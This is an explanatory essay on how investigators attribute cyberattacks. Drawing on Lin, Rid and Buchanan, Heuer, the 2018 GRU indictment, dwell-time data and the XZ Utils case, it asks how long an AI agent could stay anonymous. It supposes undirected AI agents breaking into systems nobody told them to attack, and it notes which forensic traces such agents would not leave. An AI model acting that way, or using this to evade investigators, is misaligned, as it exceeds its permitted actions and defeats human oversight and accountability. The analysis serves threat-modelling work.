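# Attribution of AI-run cyberattacks: how long an AI could stay anonymous and who might be blamed

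## How investigators find out who is behind a cyberattack

Attribution is the work of finding out who is responsible for a cyber intrusion and stating how confident one is in the answer. Police forces, intelligence agencies and private security companies all do it, and nearly every response to an attack, from an indictment to a military strike, has to wait for the result. According to some arguments about dangerous AI, an AI system acting through computer networks could therefore delay the human response or turn it against the wrong party, because nobody would know what was attacking. These systems are AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses its own next step and carries it out with software tools. The arguments assume that attribution is weak enough for an agent to stay hidden. Whether that is true depends on which traces investigators rely on and how many of those traces only a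 person leaves.

### Four questions inside "who did it?"

The security scholar Herbert Lin explains attribution with an invented case in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. An intruder breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. The intruder is George, a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group, who took over Karen's computer from a keyboard in Greece. The head of the group is a close friend of a senior officer in the FSB, the Russian security service. Two weeks before the break-in, the two friends had dinner and the officer complained about some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but neither of them mentioned hacking.

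Lin's example raises three questions: which machines the intrusion ran through, who operated them and who ordered the operation. The machines were Karen's and the one in Greece, and George operated them. The third question is harder. Lin asks, slightly more broadly, who is "ultimately responsible", and he thinks one could make a plausible case for the gang, Russia, China or even Greece. A state's involvement can range from forbidding hacking it cannot stop to tolerating it, encouraging it, directing it or doing it. Governments have not agreed where on that scale responsibility begins, and technical evidence cannot settle the question.

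AI agents add the question of whether any person ordered the operation, which Lin's case does not raise. Lin does remark that the perpetrator might be a program that someone had set to run autonomously, and the version published in the *Journal of International Affairs*, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, says only that the perpetrator is "often" a human being pressing the keys. But a person who sets a program running for that purpose still intends the attack. In an AI-run intrusion, where an agent chooses and carries out most of the steps, there may be no such person. Suppose George's computer belonged instead to a shipping firm, which had given an agent some research to do, and the agent broke into the San Francisco machine because the answer was there. The question about machines would have the same answer as before. The firm would be the operator, meaning whoever deploys an agent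 or conducts an intrusion, but nobody would have ordered the break-in. An agent that attacks a system no person told it to attack is an undirected AI agent.

The nearest human parallel to an undirected AI agent in Lin's essay is a subordinate in a loosely run organisation who does what he believes his leader wants and goes too far. Lin writes that responsibility in such a case is diffuse, but does not discuss it further. An undirected agent would also complicate an earlier step. For Lin, attribution starts once investigators have separated deliberate harm from accident, and they often presume malice from the behaviour alone because nothing else would plausibly explain it. An undirected agent's intrusion would look deliberate because its steps would follow one another toward a goal, and an investigator would naturally start looking for the person whose goal it was.

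### From the first alert to a confidence level

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the standard account of how investigators work, dividing the process into three layers. At the tactical layer, analysts establish how the intrusion worked; at the operational layer, what kind of campaign and attacker they are dealing with; and at the strategic layer, who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical layer to the strategic one, since a log file can show how an intruder got in but hardly ever why. Practitioners still use the scheme, and *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a working guide for analysts, starts from it. Rid and Buchanan refused to turn it into a checklist, and all the analysts they consulted opposed having one. The stages below therefore follow the usual order, but real investigations return to earlier stages.

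Most investigations begin with an alert. Scanning software finds an "indicator of compromise", a technical trace of malicious activity, or someone reports a computer behaving oddly. The trace may be a single fact such as an internet address, a hash (a short string that software computes from a file and that stays the same unless the file changes), or a pattern of behaviour, such as deceptive emails to junior staff followed by remote logins from their machines. Organisations can't investigate every alert because there are more incidents than investigators. They focus on incidents that do damage, and Rid and Buchanan note that a breach with no obvious harm may get a partial look or none. An intruder who does no obvious harm can therefore stay unidentified without having hidden.

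Next the investigators secure logs, memory contents and copies of malicious files from the machines. These can show which commands the intruder gave and where the connection came from, but they can soon be lost. An internet provider may keep its record of which customer had which address only briefly, and some providers put many customers behind one address. In Lin's example, the investigators trace the Arkansas address to its provider, subpoena the subscriber's name and arrive at Karen's door with a search warrant. On her machine they may find malware that periodically contacts an address in Greece. They then have to start again under another country's law, by asking the Greek authorities for help or, if that fails, by hacking the Greek machine. They continue until they reach the computer where the attack originated or can trace it no further.

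Analysts can rarely identify an attacker from a single intrusion, so they compare it with earlier ones. Where servers, code and habits overlap, they treat the intrusions as the work of one team and give the cluster, called a threat group, a label such as APT1 or APT28. The tools and habits by which analysts recognise a threat group are its technique profile. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* puts this technical grouping at one end of a scale and the naming of a responsible party at the other, so attribution can partly succeed. How intrusions are grouped also depends partly on who groups them. Rid and Buchanan heard from analysts that one company may see a small campaign where another sees a large one. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a paper for a security-industry conference, traces differences in how analysts characterise attackers to what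 each research team can see, its position and its incentives.

Investigators need other evidence to link a labelled group to an organisation. In 2013, Mandiant, a US security company, tied APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It compared the group's targets with China's industrial priorities, the group's apparent location with the unit's premises in Shanghai, and the group's apparent skills with the unit's recruitment of English speakers trained in network security. Mandiant stated high confidence in the link, but acknowledged the unlikely possibility that another secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had spent years doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

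Researchers have begun to automate the matching. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a set of cooperating language-model agents that take in technique profiles, indicators, malware details and timelines, and return the most probable culprit with a written justification. As defined in the paper, the system must choose its answer from a set of known threat actors. A first-time attacker, whether human or AI, is not in that set, so the system would have to attribute the attack to someone else.

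Human analysts can make the same mistake. The intelligence profession's standard guard against it is *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer of the CIA set out in a chapter of that name in his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every reasonable explanation before judging any of them, then draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis. Evidence is useful to the extent that it distinguishes between hypotheses, so the analyst removes any item that fits them all. A fever, for example, shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one. The analyst then tries to disprove the hypotheses and treats the one with the least evidence against it as the most likely. Evidence in favour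 counts for much less, because it is easy to compile a long list of supporting facts for almost any hypothesis. Before reporting, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on one or two items that might be false. The report gives the likelihood of all the hypotheses and lists future events that would show the analysis to be wrong.

Two of Heuer's warnings apply directly to AI. The first is that analysts can't choose a hypothesis they never listed, so investigators who leave out "no person ordered this" will end up concluding that a person did. The second is that analysts shouldn't reject a hypothesis just because they lack evidence for it. Heuer's example is deception, which leaves little evidence when done well, so analysts should keep it on the list until they have disproved it or have searched systematically and found nothing. An intrusion that runs for thirty hours without a pause,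 for example, could be the work of a team in shifts or of an AI agent, whether a government sent it, a gang sent it or nobody did. The lack of a pause is weak evidence about whether people or an AI carried out the intrusion and no evidence about who ordered it, so analysts using Heuer's matrix would disregard it when deciding who gave the order.

It is unclear whether Heuer's method improves judgement. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation twelve facts and asked them which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. Half had just trained in the method. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the most likely tribe had a 46% chance and the runner-up 31%. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained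 analysts whose answers the researchers could score. More trained than untrained analysts considered which facts helped distinguish between tribes (20 against 8), but fewer considered base rates, meaning how common each tribe was to begin with (3 against 13). An analyst considering whether an undirected agent carried out an intrusion also needs a base rate, a rough estimate of how often that happens, before looking at the clues. That is hard to estimate because the record of such intrusions is short. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, criticises Heuer for guarding against psychological bias while ignoring errors of logic. Neither criticism applies to the method's simplest step, writing down the unlikely explanation.

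An attribution is a judgement with a stated level of confidence. Lin quotes the definitions used by US intelligence agencies. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but too thin or too poorly corroborated to justify high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or the sources are doubtful. To explain how weak clues can add up to a strong conclusion, Lin compares them to several radars that each detect a target faintly in the same place. If three radars each give a false alarm on one sweep in three, and their errors are independent, all three will give a false alarm on the same sweep only once in 27. Clues are no longer independent in a false flag, where evidence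 is planted to make an intrusion look like someone else's work, because one deceiver can fake the language, the working hours and the code.

The confidence a government needs in an attribution depends on what it plans to do with it, and Lin observes that policymakers often have to act on low or moderate confidence. They can also keep the finding private. ORF America's *Background Paper No. 18* notes that malicious incidents are common but public attributions are rare. Publishing a finding can also give investigators more evidence. When the Russian security company Kaspersky exposed a Spanish-language spying campaign called Careto in 2014, its operators dismantled it within an hour. Rid and Buchanan point out that how operators shut down a campaign is a clue, since a slow shutdown may mean that a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

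### What each kind of evidence shows

The nine kinds of evidence below differ in how easily someone can fake them. For AI the last column matters more.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | Does it depend on a human operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and addresses | Links between intrusions; who rented or owned the machines | A hijacked machine implicates its owner | No: an agent needs machines too |
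| Code reuse | A shared author or supplier | Many attackers use the same tools | No, though an agent can write fresh code each time |
| Technique profile | A match with a known threat group | Others can copy published habits | Partly: the habits may be the AI model's, not the operator's |
| Working hours | A time zone and a working week | Easy to fake | Yes |
| Language | A native language; a computer's settings | Easy to fake | Mostly: settings on the operator's own computer may survive |
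| Personal slips | A real name, a face or an address | Someone may have borrowed or stolen the identity | Yes |
| Payments | One purse behind separate accounts | False names, layered transfers | No: someone or something has to pay |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, motives, chain of command | Fragments out of context; planted talk | Yes, if the aim is to find an order |
| Human informants | Who approved the operation | The source may lie or know only a part | Yes |

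Investigators rely heavily on servers to link attacks. Setting up servers takes money and effort, so attackers reuse them, which ties one operation to another. A rented server leaves records with the hosting company, one the attacker owns may give away a location, and a hijacked one leads to another victim. Shared code can also link operations, but the more common the code, the weaker the evidence. Analysts were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and a spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not in general circulation. The security company FireEye also described "digital quartermasters" who supply the same software to several affiliated groups, so a match in code may identify the supplier rather than the group that carried out the attack.

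Working hours and language are the clues that most impress outsiders, but they are among the weakest. In a 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers, US prosecutors showed that the officers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends, Shanghai time. Kaspersky's researchers attributed the Careto malware to Spanish speakers because the machines it was written on had Spanish-language settings, and because of slang, some of it rude, that they thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue easy to fake, but report that investigators still use them to corroborate what they already suspect. An AI agent doesn't need breaks and has no native language. If it is active only during office hours, that may be because a person supervises it then, or because someone chose the schedule to mislead investigators.

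Investigators have had their best luck when suspects slip up. The founder of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier to ask for technical help, and that older trail included an email address with his real name. A researcher at the US security company CrowdStrike started from a hacker's handle, "cpyy", connected it through registration data to a man named Chen Ping, and found Chen's online photo album. The researcher used pictures in a folder titled "office" to locate a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of another Chinese army unit. Some large security companies distrust this kind of research into personas. When it works, it is because people have a life before and outside the job and carry bits of it into their work. An AI agent can also make mistakes, and some may expose its operator, but it has no personal life to carry into its work.

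The best evidence of who ordered an operation comes from outside the intrusion itself. In 1998 US investigators discovered that foreign spies had been inside the networks of the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a campaign they called Moonlight Maze. The FBI's forensic data was not enough to establish who was responsible. A military task force added intercepted signals, human sources and old overhead photographs, which it used to check whether suspect buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. Together, this evidence allowed a reasonably certain attribution to the Russian government. Lin mentions that US agencies reportedly attributed the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea with the help of monitoring tools they had planted in advance, and he thinks that a spy in the right leader's office, together with technical forensics, could be conclusive. The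 need for such sources is why Rid and Buchanan believe that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. This kind of evidence also depends most heavily on people, since officials have to discuss an operation before anyone can overhear them. If the attacker were an AI agent acting without human direction, there would be no such discussion to intercept. Heuer's method would have analysts include that silence in their matrix of evidence and hypotheses, since missing evidence counts when a hypothesis predicts that it should be there. But the silence would be only weak evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because competent officials also keep quiet.

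Analysts also draw two inferences that don't rest on any single trace. The first is that a sophisticated attack came from a well-resourced attacker. Stuxnet used four or five "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's maker, and its developers must have tested it on the same model of centrifuge that Iran used, which left very few governments and no private group as suspects. AI agents that supply expertise cheaply weaken the evidence from the zero-days but not from the testing, because an attacker would still need the centrifuges. The second inference is that the attacker is someone who benefits from the attack. Lin lists geopolitics among the sources of attribution, including who wanted the attack and who is in a quarrel with the victim. A large company or government nearly always has such an adversary, so investigators who reason this way would blame the wrong party for an intrusion that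 an AI agent carried out without anyone's direction.

### The 2018 indictment of twelve Russian officers

On 13 July 2018 US prosecutors published charges against twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over hacking during the 2016 presidential election. The indictment, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, 2018), gives officers' ranks and job titles, places the commander of the GRU's Unit 26165 at 20 Komsomolskiy Prospekt in Moscow, and names the senior lieutenant who allegedly sent the deceptive email that gave the hackers access to the account of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman.

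Much of the published evidence comes from shared accounts and payments. The officers used an account at a link-shortening service to disguise the link in their email to the chairman of 19 March 2016. They had registered that account with an email address that they also used for a rented server. The money for the server came from an account at an online cryptocurrency service. The same account funded the web address of DCLeaks, a site that published stolen emails and claimed to be the work of American activists, which linked the theft to the publication. Another pool of bitcoin paid for a virtual private network, a service that masks a user's location, and then for a server in Malaysia that hosted DCLeaks. In July someone used that network to log in to the Twitter account of "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone Romanian hacker with no connection to the site. The officers registered the DCLeaks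 address with bitcoin they had mined themselves, and some of it also went to the false identity that renewed a web domain written into their malware.

The hackers had tried to avoid being traced. They used hundreds of email accounts, sometimes a new one for each purchase, along with false names, relay computers in several countries and software to wipe their traces. They also deleted logs on the victims' machines and on their own control server. But about a hundred of the email accounts sent payment requests to a single dedicated mailbox, and bitcoin transactions are all recorded in a public ledger. One request was for exactly 0.026043 bitcoin, and a matching payment appeared in the ledger shortly afterwards.

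Web searches gave investigators a clue to who was behind the online persona Guccifer 2.0. On 14 June 2016 the Democratic National Committee announced through its security company that Russian government hackers had broken into its network. The next day, between 4:19 and 4:56 p.m. Moscow time, someone using a Moscow server that Unit 74455 managed searched for a series of phrases to check the English, including "some hundreds of sheets", "think twice about" and "worldwide known". At 7:02 that evening Guccifer 2.0 published his first post, which claimed sole credit for the hack and contained several of the phrases.

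Nothing on the victims' computers would have recorded those searches. The investigators must have had another source, perhaps a search company's records, an intelligence agency's access to the server, or both. The grand jury did not disclose that source or explain how it knew which officer was at which keyboard. The US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses* describes the charges as allegations. They will probably remain allegations because Russia and the United States have no extradition agreement, and Dark Reading's *Mueller Probe Yields Hacking Indictments for 12 Russian Military Officers* called it unlikely that the accused would ever face an American court. Meduza's *Three days before Trump sits down with Putin, the U.S. Justice Department* (2018) offers some outside support for the claims about the unit's work, though less for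 the list of twelve officers. It reports that in October 2017 the Russian news site The Insider linked the hacking of Emmanuel Macron's emails to a named man and found that he had served in Unit 26165.

If the GRU had given the same job to an AI agent, the agent would have written good English without needing to check its idioms. Nobody would have spent six years building online personas, as one of the accused allegedly did, and the network activity would not have followed Moscow office hours. The leased servers, web addresses and payments would still have existed, because someone has to host the malware and pay the bill. It is hard to predict whether investigators could have connected them as easily. The officers were identified largely because they saved money and effort by using the same mailbox and the same funds for too many purposes. An agent might have kept a hundred accounts strictly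 separate, or it might have reused whatever was available. The commander would still have worked in an office on Komsomolskiy Prospekt and reported to superiors, so interception and informants could still have exposed him. The agent would have replaced the lieutenants under him, whose habits gave investigators much of what they published.

If an agent acted without orders, there would be no commander to identify either. Investigators might trace its servers and payments to whoever deployed it, unless it ran on hijacked machines and stolen money. If they did, they would have an operator with the means to mount the attack but no sign of an order. They would have to decide whether no order was given or they had failed to find it, and a lack of intercepted orders would fit both explanations.

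## How long human-run attacks have gone unattributed

Human-run attacks provide a baseline for how long an AI could stay anonymous, but the baseline depends on whether the count ends at detection, private attribution or public attribution. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its detection. Investigators may then need weeks or years to conclude privately who was responsible. Public attribution, in which a government or company names the party it holds responsible, may come much later or never.

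If an AI's anonymity is supposed to delay the human response, the private conclusion matters most. A government that knows what is attacking it can cut off servers, warn allies or retaliate without telling the public. The private conclusion is also the hardest of the three to put a date on. Security companies publish dwell times and researchers count the days until public attribution, but intelligence agencies don't announce when they reached their conclusions.

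### From entry to detection

In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the company's annual report, also gives a median of 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Much of the gap comes from the intruders' different aims. An extortion gang ends its own dwell time when it reveals itself to collect money, while a spy gains from staying hidden longer. The overall median therefore depends on the mix of attackers as well as the skill of the defenders.

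Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in dwell time from 11 to 14 days largely to intruders who settle in edge devices. These are routers and similar machines at the border of a network, and they usually lack monitoring software. Dwell times for BRICKSTORM, a backdoor on such devices, reached nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time they found an intruder who had been there that long, the record of how it got in had been gone for about ten months. A long dwell time therefore also slows the next stage, because investigators start with less evidence.

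Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024, and learned of it from someone outside in the rest. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, although some malware did query language models while it ran. The figures are therefore a reasonable baseline for human-run attacks, but they have a large gap because they cover only intrusions that somebody noticed and asked Mandiant to investigate. The median excludes intruders who are still undetected, including any who have been in a network for years.

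### From entry to a public name

The best public data on attribution delays come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project that collects reports of attacks from news outlets, companies and governments. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. In EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which covers attributions recorded since 2022, most come within four months of an incident's start. A significant number come much later, some after 50 months or more.

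Four months understates how long governments usually take to attribute an attack. The tracker also includes security companies' reports, leaks by officials and attackers' claims of responsibility, and it counts each attribution separately, so an incident that five parties attribute appears five times. Claims and leaks tend to come earlier than official statements and indictments. An activist group that claims responsibility on the day of its attack lowers the typical delay, even though identifying it took no investigation.

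EuRepoC also finds that attribution is getting faster on average, but warns that old operations still awaiting attribution can affect the figure. Some of the improvement is probably due to the data for recent years not yet including slow attributions. For example, an attack that began in January 2025 can't have an attribution delay of 50 months recorded until March 2029.

Leaving out unsolved cases distorts the averages more seriously. Suppose investigators attribute seven out of ten attacks, after 40, 60, 80, 90, 100, 600 and 700 days, and never solve the other three. The median delay among the solved cases is 90 days. If the three unsolved attacks count as longer than any of the others, the median for all ten is between 100 and 600 days. An attacker planning ahead would care about the second median, but no one can calculate it properly from public datasets, because they leave out undetected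 attacks.

A few slow cases can also pull the mean far above the typical case. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) measures a related lag, the time between a data breach and its entry in a public database. For 214 entries from the second half of 2012, the average delay was 190 days and the median was only 49. A quarter took 18 days or less, and a tenth took 570 days or more. Public sources also favour noisy attacks, so a quiet intruder is less likely to appear in any of these counts. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* found that since January 2023 denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic, had made up 30% of the incidents in the media but 15% of those in EuRepoC's database.

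### Six dated cases

Individual cases allow a rough distinction between when officials privately identified an attacker and when they publicly named it. For five of the six attacks below, the *Washington Post* reported the conclusions of US officials or agencies before the US government formally named anyone. Officials had reached those conclusions by the date of the report, but may have done so some time earlier.

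| Attack | Start of the count | Press report of officials' private view | Formal naming | Days to formal naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017, outbreak | 14 June 2017 (33 days) | US names North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 221 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017, outbreak | 12 January 2018 (199 days) | UK and US name the Russian military, 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| Olympic Destroyer | 9 February 2018, attack | 24 February 2018 (15 days) | US charges six GRU officers, 19 October 2020 | 983 |
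| Attempt on the OPCW | 13 April 2018, officers caught | None | Netherlands names the GRU, 4 October 2018 | 174 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020, disclosure | 13 December 2020 (same day) | US names Russia's foreign intelligence service, 15 April 2021 | 123 |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022, attack | 24 March 2022 (28 days) | US, UK and EU name Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 |

WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It locked files, demanded ransom and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya looked like ransomware but destroyed data, first in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. Olympic Destroyer hit the computer systems of the Winter Games in South Korea during the opening ceremony, and its makers had planted false clues pointing to other countries. The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In the SolarWinds operation, spies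 hid a backdoor in updates to a company's network-management software, and its customers installed the updates. The attack on Viasat disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe in the first hours of Russia's full-scale invasion.

The choice of starting date matters most for SolarWinds. The company's own reconstruction, published in early 2021, placed the intruders in its network by 4 September 2019. The public did not learn of the operation until 466 days after that date, and no one was formally blamed until 589 days after it. The other successful attacks in the table were meant to disrupt, so their victims noticed at once, although the intruders had often been inside for some time before they struck.

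The attribution dates are also less definite than a table suggests. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. A British minister blamed North Korea for WannaCry in a radio interview in October 2017, almost two months before the White House did. On 5 January 2021, US agencies described the SolarWinds operation as likely Russian in origin, 23 days after its disclosure and 100 days before they named the service responsible.

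Still, in four of the five cases with a leak, officials held a private view much sooner than they stated it publicly. For Olympic Destroyer, the leak came 15 days after the attack and the formal statement came after 983. The exception is NotPetya, where the report came only 34 days before the formal statement. But the *Post* wrote that the CIA had reached its conclusion with high confidence in November 2017, at least 77 days before the announcement. Governments did not have a settled answer for all of that time. The National Security Agency reportedly had only moderate confidence in its early finding on WannaCry, and a prosecutor needs evidence that can go before a court. But an attacker who expected officials to have no suspect for 221 days after WannaCry, or 983 days after Olympic Destroyer, would have been wrong.

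### Why governments wait before naming a culprit

The delay in publicly attributing the attempted hack of the OPCW came mostly from the decision about when to speak, rather than from the investigation. On 11 April 2018, British intelligence warned the Dutch that Russians might be trying to get into the organisation's network from close by. Two days later, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four GRU officers in a car parked near its headquarters, with a Wi-Fi antenna, a computer and specialist hacking equipment. Although the Dutch had the culprits that day, they expelled them and then waited 174 days before telling the public. They later showed reporters a receipt for the taxi ride from a GRU barracks to Moscow airport.

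*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) uses the case to show how governments decide whether to go public. Because the story didn't leak, the Dutch could choose when to announce it and coordinate with other countries, and the Dutch and British prime ministers issued a joint statement. The Dutch also lost little intelligence by going public, since the evidence came from catching people in a car. A similar press conference would have been much harder if they had learned the same facts through secret access to the GRU's computers.

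Intelligence sources weigh heavily in such decisions because an accusation reveals to the accused what the accuser can see. The operator may then change its methods, go quiet or abandon the operation, and an allied agency watching the same intruder may lose its view too. A government therefore usually wants to learn all it can by watching before it accuses anyone. But an accusation can also yield intelligence. The operator may leave clues by shutting down in a hurry, and Egloff and Smeets suggest that a government with very good coverage might expose the techniques it finds hardest to observe, in the hope that the operator will switch to ones it can observe more easily.

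Whether naming an attacker is worthwhile depends on what a government hopes to achieve. It may want to mark certain conduct as unacceptable, build a case for sanctions or prompt defenders to act. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, said that network administrators patch a flaw faster once they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. Deterrence is a weaker reason. Columbia University researchers who examined disclosures about nine threat groups found that the disclosures interrupted operations for a while but did not deter similar behaviour.

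Coordinating with allies can also delay an accusation. A joint accusation carries more weight, particularly for a smaller country, but every partner has to agree on the evidence and the wording. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have shortened that process. Still, EuRepoC finds joint attributions exceptionally rare. Diplomacy affects the timing too. According to Egloff and Smeets, the United States used its 2014 indictment of Chinese army officers as leverage while the two countries were preparing a presidential summit. A badly timed accusation can also spoil such talks or prejudice a later trial.

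Domestic politics can push a government towards or away from publicly naming an attacker. A successful attribution makes an intelligence agency look competent and helps it defend its budget, while press coverage of a break-in can force ministers to speak before they are ready. Some attackers also want the attention. In a hypothetical case from Egloff and Smeets, the Islamic State briefly knocks British government websites offline, and naming the group would not shame it but might convince the public that it was capable of far worse.

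Governments do not fully control the timing of attribution, because several parties often track the same operation. Canada's signals intelligence agency and Kaspersky, for instance, both tracked a French spying campaign. A company can publish first, and when a campaign has victims in many countries, many people have the chance to talk. Some governments make formal accusations far more often than others. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, compared 164 accusations by four governments: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan.

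Russia had just invaded Ukraine when its forces attacked Viasat, so Western governments had little diplomatic relationship left to protect and were already coordinating sanctions. That probably explains much of why they attributed the attack so quickly. For Olympic Destroyer, the United States made its formal accusation through a criminal indictment, which takes longer to prepare than a press release.

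Governments would have fewer reasons to stay silent about an attack by an AI agent that no one was directing. There would be no summit to protect and no foreign official whose conversations had revealed the attacker. A government might still say nothing while it watched what the agent did next or worked out whether a state was behind it, so its silence would not be evidence that the agent had gone unrecognised.

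### The unidentified author of the XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known recent exception to this pattern of early private conclusions is "Jia Tan", the name used by whoever planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small compression program included in nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained it alone, was struggling to keep up. According to The Intercept (2024), Jia Tan offered help and spent years gaining his trust. On 29 June 2022, according to a chronology by BTW Media, Collin wrote publicly that Jia Tan was in effect already a co-maintainer. By the end of that year Jia Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan released a version of the program for the first time.

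The backdoor appeared in XZ Utils in February and March 2024. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, it was meant to give one party exclusive hidden access, through the major Linux distributions, to the software that Linux machines use for remote logins. On 29 March 2024, a Microsoft engineer running a routine test at home noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ Utils. The malicious code lasted only weeks after about two years of preparation.

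Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a self-published history of the affair last updated on 19 July 2026, states that the operator has never been identified and argues that this may never change. That update came 842 days after the discovery, which is still less than the 983 days before the formal accusation over Olympic Destroyer. More tellingly, officials' view of Olympic Destroyer reached the press after 15 days, while no comparable leak has emerged about XZ.

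The project's code history and much of its correspondence were public, but amateur and professional investigators learned little from them. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024), contributors tried to locate Jia Tan from the times at which the account was active. One argued that an earlier guess of three hours ahead of Greenwich should have been three hours behind. The same contributor noted that this pointed to a few Atlantic islands and the eastern edge of South America, an unlikely base for such an operation. Another pointed out that a time zone can be faked. Someone replied that changing a computer's clock setting is much easier than working at odd hours. An AI agent would find it as easy to work at odd hours as to change the clock setting.

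The operation also avoided many of the traces that exposed the GRU officers in the 2018 indictment. No payment trail has been reported, and the backdoor was discovered before it had any known victims, so analysts had no series of break-ins to compare. Jia Tan's known dealings with the project consisted of two years of code and written messages, which an AI agent can now produce and which give investigators few chances to connect the persona to a person.

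A government may privately know who attacked XZ Utils. The attack failed before it did much damage, so a government would gain less by naming the attacker than it did after NotPetya, and it might have to reveal a valuable source. An agency might also prefer to watch the same operators at work elsewhere. Public evidence can't show whether governments are keeping quiet or don't know. XZ Utils therefore shows that an operator can stay publicly anonymous for more than two years, but investigators may have privately identified the operator within a few days, much later or not at all.

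### Whether attribution improves with the stakes

XZ Utils is an awkward case for an influential argument about which attackers can stay anonymous. In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that anonymous attacks are common on low-value targets and rare on high-value ones because the difficulty of attribution depends on the scale of the attack and the value of the target, as well as on technology. Minor break-ins get little attention, whereas a government whose power grid has failed will assign its best people, use its intelligence sources and ask its allies for help. An ambitious attack also takes more preparation and deception, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

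Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker would gain 1 unit from attacking a small target and lose 10 if the victim retaliated, and that the victim has a 5% chance of identifying the attacker and retaliating. The expected loss is 0.5, so the attack is worthwhile. If the gain and the loss from retaliation are both a hundred times larger, the attack is still worthwhile, with a gain of 100 against an expected loss of 50. But if the larger attack also raises the chance of identification and retaliation to 20%, the expected loss is 200 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. When a small attack is worthwhile, a larger one will be too unless the chance of identification and retaliation rises or the punishment grows faster than the gain.

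The cases above give that idea some support. Governments eventually named a culprit for every attack in the table, and the press reported a private conclusion about most of the damaging ones within weeks. Egloff and Smeets observe that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. NotPetya shows how damage produces evidence. It struck companies in many countries, and each had its own logs and investigators and a reason to find out what had happened.

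But a table of solved cases can't show how many large attacks remain unsolved. XZ Utils is one unsolved case, and the Shadow Brokers are another. From August 2016, the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, including one that the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya later used. Few victims have had more skill or a stronger motive to find the culprit, yet no government is known to have named one. The agency may have found out and kept quiet, but the case still suggests that high stakes don't guarantee a public answer.

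The stakes also don't predict how quickly an attack is publicly attributed. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, yet took 233 days to blame Russia for it. The FBI blamed North Korea for the much smaller attack on Sony Pictures 25 days after it came to light. This is weak evidence against Lindsay, whose argument concerns the ability and willingness to investigate rather than the timing of public announcements. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* reports no relationship between the size of a breach and the delay before it entered a public database. That finding is no better as a test of Lindsay's argument, because it concerns reporting rather than attribution, but it does suggest that large incidents don't automatically come to light sooner.

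High stakes shortened the SolarWinds investigation once it began, but investigators can respond only to stakes they know about. The stakes were high from the beginning, since the customers included US government departments. However, the intruders stole information without breaking anything, and hardly anyone looked for them during the 466 days before the investigation. An attacker can therefore do something important and remain anonymous for a long time, if the important part doesn't attract attention.

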